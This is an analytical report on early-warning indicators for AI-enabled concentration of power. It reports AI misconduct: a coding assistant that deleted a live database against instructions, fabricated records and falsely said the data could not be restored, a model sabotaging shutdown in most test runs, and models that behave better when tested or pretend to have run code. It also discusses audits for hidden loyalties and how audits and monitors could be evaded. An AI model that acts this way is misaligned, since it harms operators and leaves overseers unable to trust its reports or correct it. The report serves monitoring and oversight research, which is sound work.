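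These experiments show that a sensible-looking procedure can leave judgement no better than before, but none of them tested an indicator list, so they do not show that lists fail. The RAND researchers also read 63 intelligence papers. Of these, 18 made some use of a structured technique, and only three of those 18 included indicators. The researchers judged that the papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but they did not check whether the conclusions were accurate.

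One of the three papers with indicators is relevant to power that becomes concentrated without anyone plotting it. CIA analysts adapted the method to track the spread of a form of instability that no single decision-maker was preparing. They derived their indicators from statistical models and case studies. Artner and colleagues note that such indicators rely on precedents, which may not hold when something new happens.

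### An indicator list for loss of control

The closest AI example is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a framework from the Institute for Security and Technology. It covers hypothetical cases in which an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

The framework builds on a 2019 adaptation of the method to cyber incidents by Bilyana Lilly and three colleagues. There, indicators guide what defenders collect, and an indication can trigger a planned response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep the two apart in the same way and propose seven indicators:

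- Scheming: secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the operators' while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond the permitted limits.
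- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over time.

They combine these with six warning levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
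| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

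Publishing thresholds before a crisis lets people argue about them calmly, but one of the framework's own cases shows how hard they are to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also count it as deception, self-preservation and scheming, and having three indicators in a single case is one of the conditions for level 4. It is unclear whether a case has to meet all the conditions for a level or only one. The authors take no position on the current level.

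The case also illustrates Grabo's objection to counting. The paper's definition of self-preservation includes concealing errors, and concealing an error from people also deceives them. The assistant therefore received several marks largely for one behaviour.

The framework gives some frequencies, but not the base rates that warning requires. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. This shows how often the behaviour occurs under those conditions, but not how much more often it occurs in systems that are heading for a loss of control than in other systems. The framework also cites a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, and treats this as goal misgeneralisation. It gives no figure for code written by people, so a reader cannot tell whether 12 percent is unusual.

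The paper considers some innocent explanations, but not systematically. It notes that deception can emerge without malicious intent, and that clearer instructions made some models less likely to resist shutdown. It also cites research showing that language models guess when they are uncertain. The coding assistant's false statement about restoring the data might have been such a guess, but the paper does not consider this when it classifies the case. It also does not list signs that would count against a loss of control, or explain when the warning level should be lowered.

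### Adapting the framework to people who seek power

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew their indicators from research trends, expert meetings and two simulated crises, and define them as behaviours that "could signal progression" towards a loss of control. A list for human power-seekers would need a different starting point. Under Patton's method, that would be what a particular group must do to take power, so the entries would mostly concern people's decisions about contracts, appointments and access to AI systems.

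Laboratory evidence would also mean something different. Researchers can run a model a hundred times and count how often it resists shutdown, but they cannot run repeated trials on a president. They could show that it is possible to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which would be useful evidence of capability but not an indication that anyone had done so.

Each entry would need to describe what a law-abiding government or company would do in the same situation, estimate how common that is, and note what would reduce suspicion. In the contract example, the clause might be an oversight. Suspicion should fall if the government corrects the clause when someone points it out and independent testers confirm that the system now refuses unlawful orders. It should rise if officials defend the clause and keep the testers away.

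The warning levels would also have to change. The framework's higher levels depend largely on repeated incidents and harm, and the framework acknowledges that the systems may already be in large-scale use by level 4. A self-coup may happen only once, without a series of smaller incidents first. It would make more sense to base the levels on how many effective checks remain and how quickly the group could remove them.

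Finally, the people being monitored can read the list and hide what it looks for. Some AI models already behave better when they detect a test, and a president's lawyers could similarly put a suspicious instruction in the system's configuration instead of the contract. The indicator should therefore be that the system obeys the president over the courts, wherever the instruction is written. This is harder to observe than a contract clause because somebody has to examine the system itself.

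## Candidate indicators for AI-enabled concentration of power

A first list of twelve indicators can include three on each of four subjects: who can use the best AI, whom the AI obeys, who controls the means of coercion, and which institutions can still stop the people in charge. The list is untested, and most of the indicators also occur in governments and companies that are not planning to concentrate power.

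The list ends with checks on power because a gain in power is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. A company that pulls far ahead of its rivals is less worrying if regulators can inspect its models and courts can enforce their orders.

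### Existing measures

Three existing projects could supply entries for the list, although none of their designers built them for early warning.

The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposed composite index, similar in form to the Human Development Index. It would cover at least four groups (the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society) and describe the power each has over the others. For each pair, it would record one side's resources, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side would lose by pressing or refusing a demand. The designers recommend choosing the measurements with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The index cannot be validated yet because it has no data.

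Even a finished index might miss a self-coup. If the government counts as a single actor, a president who strips the courts of their powers only shifts power within that actor, so the government's score may not change. The designers acknowledge that their groups are not uniform and leave the final breakdown to the experts. The experts could fix this by listing the executive, the legislature and the courts separately.

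The second project covers AI systems that governments and companies have already built. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six of them, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They followed each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looked for features that help a government act in authoritarian ways, such as linking civil records to police databases. They expected these features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by type of government.

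This result is a reason not to assume that democracies are safe. It also suggests that the features are weak evidence on their own. Police in both Britain and Xinjiang have linked cameras to many other databases, so an analyst can infer little about a government's intentions from such a link. The comparison is qualitative and produces no scores. Sania and colleagues chose the systems partly because enough public information existed about them, and left features that might prevent abuse to future work. Nobody has checked whether the features they identified predict anything.

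The third project, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), is a formal threat model of when a civilian authority could lose practical control of important computing systems while keeping all its legal powers. "Capture" here means a condition of the infrastructure, which can arise without anyone intending it. The model describes a military computing system run by five AI agents, each with a narrow job and its own permissions, just after a lawful order to stop a dangerous program. Under normal starting conditions, no single agent can restart the program, but ten of the 31 possible groups of agents can (counting single agents as groups). The model also includes four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. None is dangerous alone, but seven of the 16 possible combinations are.

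A reviewer who approved each agent separately under those starting conditions would therefore find nothing wrong. Sahoo and Shenk worked out these results by hand, without code or an experiment. They make no claim about how often real systems have this weakness, or about political outcomes. Their model still suggests a drill that a monitor could use, in which a lawful authority orders a system to stop and checks a week later that it is still off.

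### The list

In the table, entries 1 to 3 concern access to AI, 4 to 6 loyalty, 7 to 9 coercion and 10 to 12 checks. The second column shows whether each entry is an event or a trend and where it comes from. If the column names a source, that source identified the danger but did not necessarily propose it as a warning sign. "Derived" means the entry comes from reasoning about what a power-seeker would have to do. The innocent explanations are judgements, and the lead times are rough guesses based on how many steps would remain.

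| Indicator | Kind and origin | Step it could reveal | Commonest innocent explanation | What would count against it | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company's internal models pull further ahead of its public ones | Trend; Forethought | A few people gain abilities that outsiders cannot match or assess | Testing before release takes time | Outside testers use the internal models and publish their findings | Months to years, but less if AI speeds up AI research |
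| 2. Fewer people can use the best models | Trend; Forethought | People who might object lose sight of the work | The developer is afraid of theft | Several independent bodies keep full access | Months to years |
| 3. A senior figure obtains a version without safeguards | Event; Forethought | Someone acquires a tool that will help plan a seizure | Safety researchers need such versions for tests | The access expires and outsiders review the logs | Weeks to months |
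| 4. A developer changes its models' rules without disclosing it | Event; Forethought | Someone builds in a loyalty | The change is minor, or publishing it would help attackers | Independent reviewers see both sets of rules and test the model against them | Months to years, until institutions depend on the model |
| 5. A system obeys a particular person over the law | Event; Forethought | A leader obtains staff who cannot refuse | Nobody settled which instruction comes first | The developer corrects it and testers confirm that the system now refuses | Months, or days if ministries or the army already use it |
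| 6. A developer ends an audit early or withholds training data from the auditors | Event; derived | Someone hides a secret loyalty | The data contain trade secrets or personal information | A second qualified auditor gets full access | Months to years |
| 7. More of a country's autonomous weapons come under one person's command | Trend; Forethought | One person gains enough force for a coup | A single command can respond faster | Other commanders keep enough force to resist | Months to years |
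| 8. Police start using personal data that people gave for another purpose | Event; Sania and colleagues | A government becomes able to find its opponents | The police are investigating ordinary crime | Courts approve the searches, and full logs show no political targets | Months to years before a seizure, but none for the first people targeted |
| 9. A lawful order fails to stop a security system, or the system restarts | Event; adapted from Sahoo and Shenk | Lawful authorities lose control of the means of force | Recovery software automatically restarts programs that stop | Engineers fix the fault and later drills succeed | Months if a drill reveals it, none during a coup |
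| 10. An oversight body loses its access, staff or powers | Event; Sania and colleagues | Someone removes a check | Budget cuts or a reorganisation | Another independent body takes over the same powers | Months |
| 11. AI takes over posts whose holders could refuse unlawful orders | Trend; Forethought | A leader stops needing other people's consent | The government wants to save money | People keep the authority to refuse at the points that matter | Months to years |
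| 12. AI-run agencies keep acting against a court ruling or an election result | Event; derived | The seizure has begun | An appeal is pending, or the change takes time | The agencies comply once the appeal fails | Days or none |

The indicators that give the earliest warning also tend to have the most believable innocent explanations, which is why the column on contrary evidence is important. For most of these indicators, an analyst learns more from how the people involved respond to questions than from first observing the indicator.

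The list omits some easily available signs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These conditions exist whether or not anyone is trying to gain power, so only a sudden change in them would deserve much attention.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which applies open-source intelligence to the danger of losing control of AI, suggests monitoring safety staffing through job advertisements and noting when executives start to describe their work as "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted". Anyone can easily check both, but safety researchers change jobs for many reasons, and "AI-driven" may just be better marketing. The paper acknowledges that some of the most diagnostic signs require privileged access. Most of the entries on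 access and loyalty also require it.

### Events and trends

An event indicator is something that happens at a particular time, usually because somebody decided on it. For example, an executive obtains an unrestricted model, or a ministry dismisses its auditors. Event indicators are useful for detecting plots, because a plotter has to take certain steps, each of which might leave a trace. A trend indicator is a change in some quantity over months or years. It is useful for detecting gradual concentration, which can happen without a plot.

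Stead and Hobbs describe three speeds at which one group could gain better AI than everyone else. A country or company might build up its lead gradually, AI that improves itself might widen the lead rapidly, or somebody might take control of existing systems almost at once by hacking, law or force. Trends are useful for detecting a gradual lead. A sudden takeover may not be preceded by any trend, so a monitor would depend entirely on events.

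A trend needs a threshold set in advance, or it will never look alarming on any particular day. For example, a ministry might have 400 payments officers, any of whom can refuse a payment that lacks legal authority, and each payment needs one officer's approval. If the ministry replaces 40 of them with AI every year, no single cut stands out, but only 40 officers remain after nine years. A better indicator than the percentage of automated posts is whether any payment can go out without a person who could refuse it. That could become true in the first year if the software handles the largest payments.

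*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which describes AI governance as a continuing game among companies, the state, the public and AI systems, warns against mistaking a temporary surge of power for a structural change. It suggests triggers for intervention, such as a market concentration index that passes a set level, or a systematic failure of the checks between these groups. It argues that without triggers agreed in advance, policymakers intervene too early or too late. Analysts can test fairly simply whether an emergency measure was temporary. If a president takes direct control of an AI system during a flood, for example, they can record when the flood ended and whether the president gave back control.

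### Two systems with known outcomes

Before applying the list to current events, it helps to try it on cases where more of the facts are known. Two of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied, one in Moscow and one in Amsterdam, had very different outcomes.

Moscow's Sfera system recognises passengers' faces so that they can pay for the metro without a ticket. Officials presented it as a modernisation project, which was plausible at the time because any large city might want shorter queues. But the system also drew on passport databases and other records unrelated to law enforcement. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no new protest was planned. This matches entry 8, and ticketless payment does not explain why protesters were targeted. A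 2022 Russian law also exempted law enforcement and the security services from its limits on biometric data, so an important check was missing.

Amsterdam's city government developed SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. The system gave officials a new way to select residents for investigation, and a suspicious observer might have worried about how they would use it. During testing, developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. Outside evaluators also examined it. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, which they did after a series of bias audits.

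An observer could not have told from the launches alone which system would be abused. The systems later differed in whom the authorities targeted and whether anyone could make them stop. Russia was already an autocracy, so Moscow's Sfera is better evidence of entrenchment than of a new power grab. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often a match with entry 8 leads to political repression.

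### Anthropic and the Department of War

Stead and Hobbs do not explain which facts made the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. A military and its supplier might disagree over price, reliability or permitted uses, but only a dispute over permitted uses is very relevant to the list. If officials had demanded systems that obey orders regardless of the law, that would point to entry 5. A company's demand for a veto over lawful operations would raise the opposite concern, that a private firm would have power over an elected government's forces.

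NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, gives some evidence of the government's general approach to suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs department and agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. It also orders a revision of the rules on autonomous weapons to keep the weapons under the chain of command, and provides for a classified annex. Someone looking for a power grab could interpret these measures as a government removing suppliers who might refuse its orders while placing its weapons under the control of one commander-in-chief.

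There are good ordinary reasons for all of this. Every army has a chain of command, and no army wants a supplier to switch off its software during an operation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists controllable systems and clear accountability as the administration's aims. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that agencies must develop the ability to adopt advanced models from multiple vendors quickly. This requirement resembles Forethought's advice to use several independent suppliers, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses an unlawful request, so it is consistent with both ordinary military needs and a concentration of power.

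The wording of the contracts and the revised weapons rules, which were due around the start of September, would help tell the interpretations apart. Suspicion should rise if the systems have to follow orders a court has blocked, or if the government drops companies for refusing unlawful uses. It should fall if independent testers find the systems refuse unlawful orders and the responsible congressional committees can read the annex.

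### Strong models kept inside companies

In June 2026, Anthropic was preparing to release its Mythos-class models to the general public, The Next Web reported. Until then, a smaller group had access. This partly matches entries 1 and 2, as would almost any powerful model in the months before its release. People with early access could, in principle, use it to gain an advantage that nobody else can see. But companies need time to test a model and add safeguards, and releasing a dangerous model immediately would create other risks.

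The release counts against the alarming interpretation, but only for that generation of models, since a company may already be using the next one. A monitor would therefore need to compare several generations and record the difference in capability as well as the delay, because the same delay produces a larger difference when progress is faster. For example, if some measure of capability doubles every twelve months, a three-month delay leaves insiders with a model about 1.2 times as capable as the public one (2^(3/12)). If AI research accelerated until the measure doubled every two months, the same delay would make the internal model about 2.8 times as capable (2^(3/2)).

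Who can use a model before its release also matters. Suspicion should be low if government testers, outside researchers and a range of employees can all use it and report what it does. It should be higher if only a few executives can, particularly if they also have a version without safeguards, because that would match entry 3.

### The White House commitment

*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) critically describes a "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, at a White House lunch attended by about 20 executives and investors. The document encourages companies to set up internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI systems, and hire an external auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be each company's own board. No public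 authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions under the commitment.

The worry is that the government could treat AI companies leniently in exchange for their support for the president. nonplus estimates that such an alliance is among the most likely routes to concentration of power. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

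However, entry 10 requires an oversight body to lose something, and a weak new promise takes no powers from an existing regulator. Governments often accept voluntary codes when they dislike regulation or when a technology is changing faster than the law. The signing was also public and included rival companies, so it would be a poor way to arrange a secret alliance with one of them.

One indicator is what happens to the audit reports. Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create their own standards body, which would help define how companies report incidents and is planned to launch by early 2027. There is less reason to worry if this body publishes the audit reports or sends them to public inspectors, and more if a company gains private exemptions from investigation or the government uses the commitment to justify closing an existing oversight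 office.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the lunch, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary as members.

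The task force brings together intelligence, military technology, consumer protection, federal staffing and public finance in one group close to the president. It has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If those reports went only to the White House, the president might learn things about the strongest AI systems that Congress and the courts could not.

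So far, though, the group's known work resembles that of an ordinary advisory body. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. The president said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes an aim of limiting regulation. This does not suggest that the government is trying to take over the companies, but it could leave them with fewer checks.

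None of the twelve entries clearly matches yet. Entry 2 would match if the task force began to decide who can use the strongest models and allowed fewer users access. Entry 10 would match if it took over the powers of an independent regulator. If the task force published its findings and then disbanded, that would count against both. The 120 days end in February 2027. An analyst who writes down these possibilities before then will find it harder to choose indicators afterwards to fit a suspect.

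## What can be observed, and by whom

Most of the twelve indicators concern events inside AI companies and government agencies. Some of these events leave traces in public records. For the rest, a monitor depends on people with inside access who are willing, or legally obliged, to share what they know. The table gives a judgement of the most that each of seven sources could show about each group of indicators.

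| Source | Access to the best AI | Loyalty of AI systems | Coercion | Checks on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and procurement | Which agencies buy which models | Contract terms, unless they are secret | Unclassified purchases of weapons and personal data | New laws, court rulings, budgets and dismissals |
| Company disclosures | Release dates, and whatever the company reports about internal models | The published rules for its models | Its policy on military and police customers | Changes to its own safety rules |
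| Energy and data-centre data | How much computing someone has, but not who uses it | Nothing | Very little | Nothing |
| Employees | Who has unrestricted versions | Unusual instructions or training | Secret projects for the army or police | Pressure on auditors and safety staff |
| Outside auditors | What internal models can do | Some hidden behaviours | Whether a system obeys an order to stop | Whether the company restricts their work |
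| Usage logs | Who used which model, and how much | Which orders a system accepts | Searches for political opponents | Whether an agency's systems obeyed a court |
| Legislative oversight | Secret agreements between government and developers | Classified contract terms | Who commands autonomous weapons | Whether officials still answer questions |

Public records are the easiest source to use, but governments are most likely to classify the contracts that matter most. Even a published contract may leave out the instructions that determine whom a system obeys. As one remedy, Longview Philanthropy suggests making governments disclose what they buy from commercial data brokers. This would help a monitor notice when police gain a new way to find a government's opponents.

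A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, cooling and a connection to the power grid. Its electricity supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do, so outsiders might notice one company or country pulling ahead. But a data centre may use about as much electricity serving millions of customers as running a private AI workforce for one executive. To tell the difference, a monitor would need developers to report how they use their computing power, as Forethought recommends.

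Usage logs could be the best evidence, because they record what people asked AI systems to do and what the systems did. Longview suggests requiring governments to keep chat logs and records of AI agents' actions, as they keep other official documents. However, whoever runs a system may be able to switch off its logs or delete them, so Forethought wants developers' security to hold even against their own senior executives. A government could also use logs to find out what its critics are asking. To guard against this, Longview suggests limiting the purposes for which officials can use the logs and having judges control access.

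Legislators can demand classified documents and question officials under oath, which no outside monitor can do. But they may lack the technical staff to understand the answers, and a majority loyal to the president may choose not to use these powers. If officials stop answering questions they used to answer, that is evidence for entry 10, the weakening of an oversight body.

### What developers have to disclose

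California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the oldest American state law on frontier AI. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains, companies under this law design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out the main duties. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments.

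The summaries cover risks from models that a company uses internally, so they might help with entry 1, the gap between internal and public models. But an independent monitor will not see them, because the law exempts them, along with incident reports and employees' reports, from California's public records act, according to a summary of the bill on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most power grabs. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that the definition excludes human-directed attacks of any size and lawful activity by the federal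 government. It may also miss a president who concentrates power using AI systems that fully follow her orders, because she has not lost control of them and may not have harmed anyone yet.

A model's secret loyalty might count as a critical safety incident, because the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. If the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the company could argue that nobody had deceived the developer.

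*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, a type of incident it might have been expected to cover.

California does not require outside audits either. One new law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations, due by 16 November, on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside companies.

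New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois has passed a broadly similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

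The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is not one of the four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

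US federal policy has mostly opposed the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". LawAI found early in 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. The White House task force has since told companies to report incidents, but those reports go to the executive branch, which a warning system may need to monitor.

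### Legal protection for employees

Employees may notice things that no disclosure rule covers. Under SB 53, any employee of a frontier developer can report a breach of the law to the authorities, and the employer may not retaliate. Only employees responsible for critical safety risks are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that doesn't involve a breach of the law, and LawAI finds it unclear who these employees are. Contractors have no protection, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.

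An engineer who learns that the chief executive has an unrestricted model may find it hard to report, because the access may be entirely legal and she would struggle to show that it could kill 50 people. She might have a stronger case if the company had promised in its published framework that nobody would have such access, because employees can report a company that breaks its own framework. A monitor could encourage companies to make such promises.

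Other laws are broader. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. The EU AI Act brings breaches of its rules under the EU's whistleblower directive, which also protects whistleblowers' family members. This matters because, as LawAI notes, spouses often both work in AI. But even these laws were not written for people who suspect that a lawful action is a step towards a power grab.

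### Why AI may prevent leaks

Legal protection for whistleblowers is useful only if some people know enough to report something. A leader who replaced human helpers with AI would have fewer people around who might talk to a journalist. Forethought's Tom Davidson adds in a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that leaders currently have to give their helpers a plausible justification. Such justifications can themselves alert people, and a leader with fewer helpers would need fewer of them.

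Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how the number of people affects the chance of a leak. Suppose N people share a secret, and each has the same small probability p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If N stays constant, the probability L that the secret comes out within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the probability that at least one person leaks in a given year. Grimes uses it as a yearly rate of exposure, and the rest of the formula adds up the risk over time.

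To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, from PRISM, was 4.09 × 10^-6, or about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case gave 2.45 × 10^-4, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

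Suppose a plot takes ten years to prepare. The table compares a traditional version with 1,000 participants to one in which AI does nearly all the work and only ten people know about it.

| Yearly leak rate per person | 1,000 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10^-6 (lowest estimate) | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 2.45 × 10^-4 (highest estimate) | 89% | 2.4% |

At either rate, the smaller group is very likely to keep its secret. The larger group's chances depend almost entirely on which rate is right, so the model does not show that leaks were ever a reliable warning. Leaks are even less reliable if preparations are quick, because the chance of one among 1,000 people over one year would be between 0.4% and 20%.

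The original paper contained a mathematical error in its treatment of groups that shrink as members die. Grimes used a formula that works only if the yearly risk stays constant, so some of his graphs showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. A reader pointed this out within days, in a comment titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk year by year. The error did not affect the calculation for groups of constant size, which the table uses.

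The estimates of p are a more serious problem. In the same discussion, another reader, Martin Robbins, argued that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three such different cases. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, which would make p too high if many others stay hidden. He also criticises Grimes for counting an institution's whole staff as conspirators, which would make p too low, as Grimes acknowledges. The PRISM estimate, for example, assumes that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about the programme. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

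Hagen also argues that one leak is not enough to expose a secret. In 2006 a technician at the phone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress got involved, but little changed until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. A warning system would need someone to investigate a leak as well as someone to provide it.

The comparison between 1,000 people and ten does not depend on the exact leak rate, but it assumes that people in both groups are equally likely to talk. A leader would probably choose the ten most loyal people, which would make a leak even less likely. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases were not conspirators. They worked at or for the institutions, noticed something wrong and objected. AI could replace these bystanders too. If a ministry automates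 its payments office, it loses the clerk who might have wondered why money was going to an unknown weapons company.

AI systems might take over some of this role. Longview is interested in government systems that can report illegal requests. This could work if the systems put the law first, but a system loyal to the leader could not be relied on to report him.

### Audits for hidden objectives

If nobody is left to report a secret loyalty, auditors may have to find it in the AI system itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early test by Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to that data failed. This is a good reason to keep a developer's refusal to share training data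 with auditors (entry 6) on the list.

A larger test gave less encouraging results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, investigated it and made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which tried many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did less well overall than the best prompting tools.

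The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might find more. But a company trying to hide a loyalty might put more effort into it than researchers building 56 test models.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a little extra training on examples of a suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small part of each model to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that does not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, even when the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour.

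It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes pretends to have run code. When only 5% of the trainable part could change, the model reached 64% of the score it got from full training on this behaviour. It reached 0% for two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

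An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using the method. None of the seven AuditBench models had a secret loyalty, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related behaviour. It falsely confessed on four of them, and said that it had a hidden objective. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless auditors can confirm it another way, such as by finding the objective in the training data. AuditBench cannot show how often its agent would accuse a model with no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models it tested had one.

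### How power-seekers could respond

Once a list of indicators is public, people can try to avoid matching it, so indicators that are hard to avoid are safer to publish. A president's lawyers can easily move a suspicious instruction out of a contract. But if monitors test the AI system itself, the president can avoid a match only by giving up the obedience she wants from it or by hiding that obedience from the testers.

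People can also stage reassuring evidence. A ministry might keep one official to approve every payment, so that a human could still refuse, but give him 10,000 payments a day. A company might show auditors a harmless model and use a different one. Longview suggests a partial defence against such a switch: calculating a short code from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and checking it against an independent registry. If the company changes the weights, the code no longer matches. A matching code would show that two models are the same, but not that either is safe. Longview also warns that states could misuse such measures to control how companies train AI.

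Alarming evidence can also be fake. An opposition party might forge a contract to make an elected government look like it is planning a coup. A plotter might arrange repeated false alarms so that people stop taking warnings seriously, much as Egypt's repeated military exercises helped disguise its attack on Israel in 1973.

Keeping the list of indicators secret makes them harder to evade, but secrecy has serious drawbacks when the suspect may be in government. Officials could quietly remove an indicator that their own side was about to trigger, and critics could not check whether the list was fair. Employees would not know which observations were worth reporting. Secrecy also prevents the list from deterring anyone. A president who knows that auditors will test AI systems for obedience to him may decide not to ask for it.

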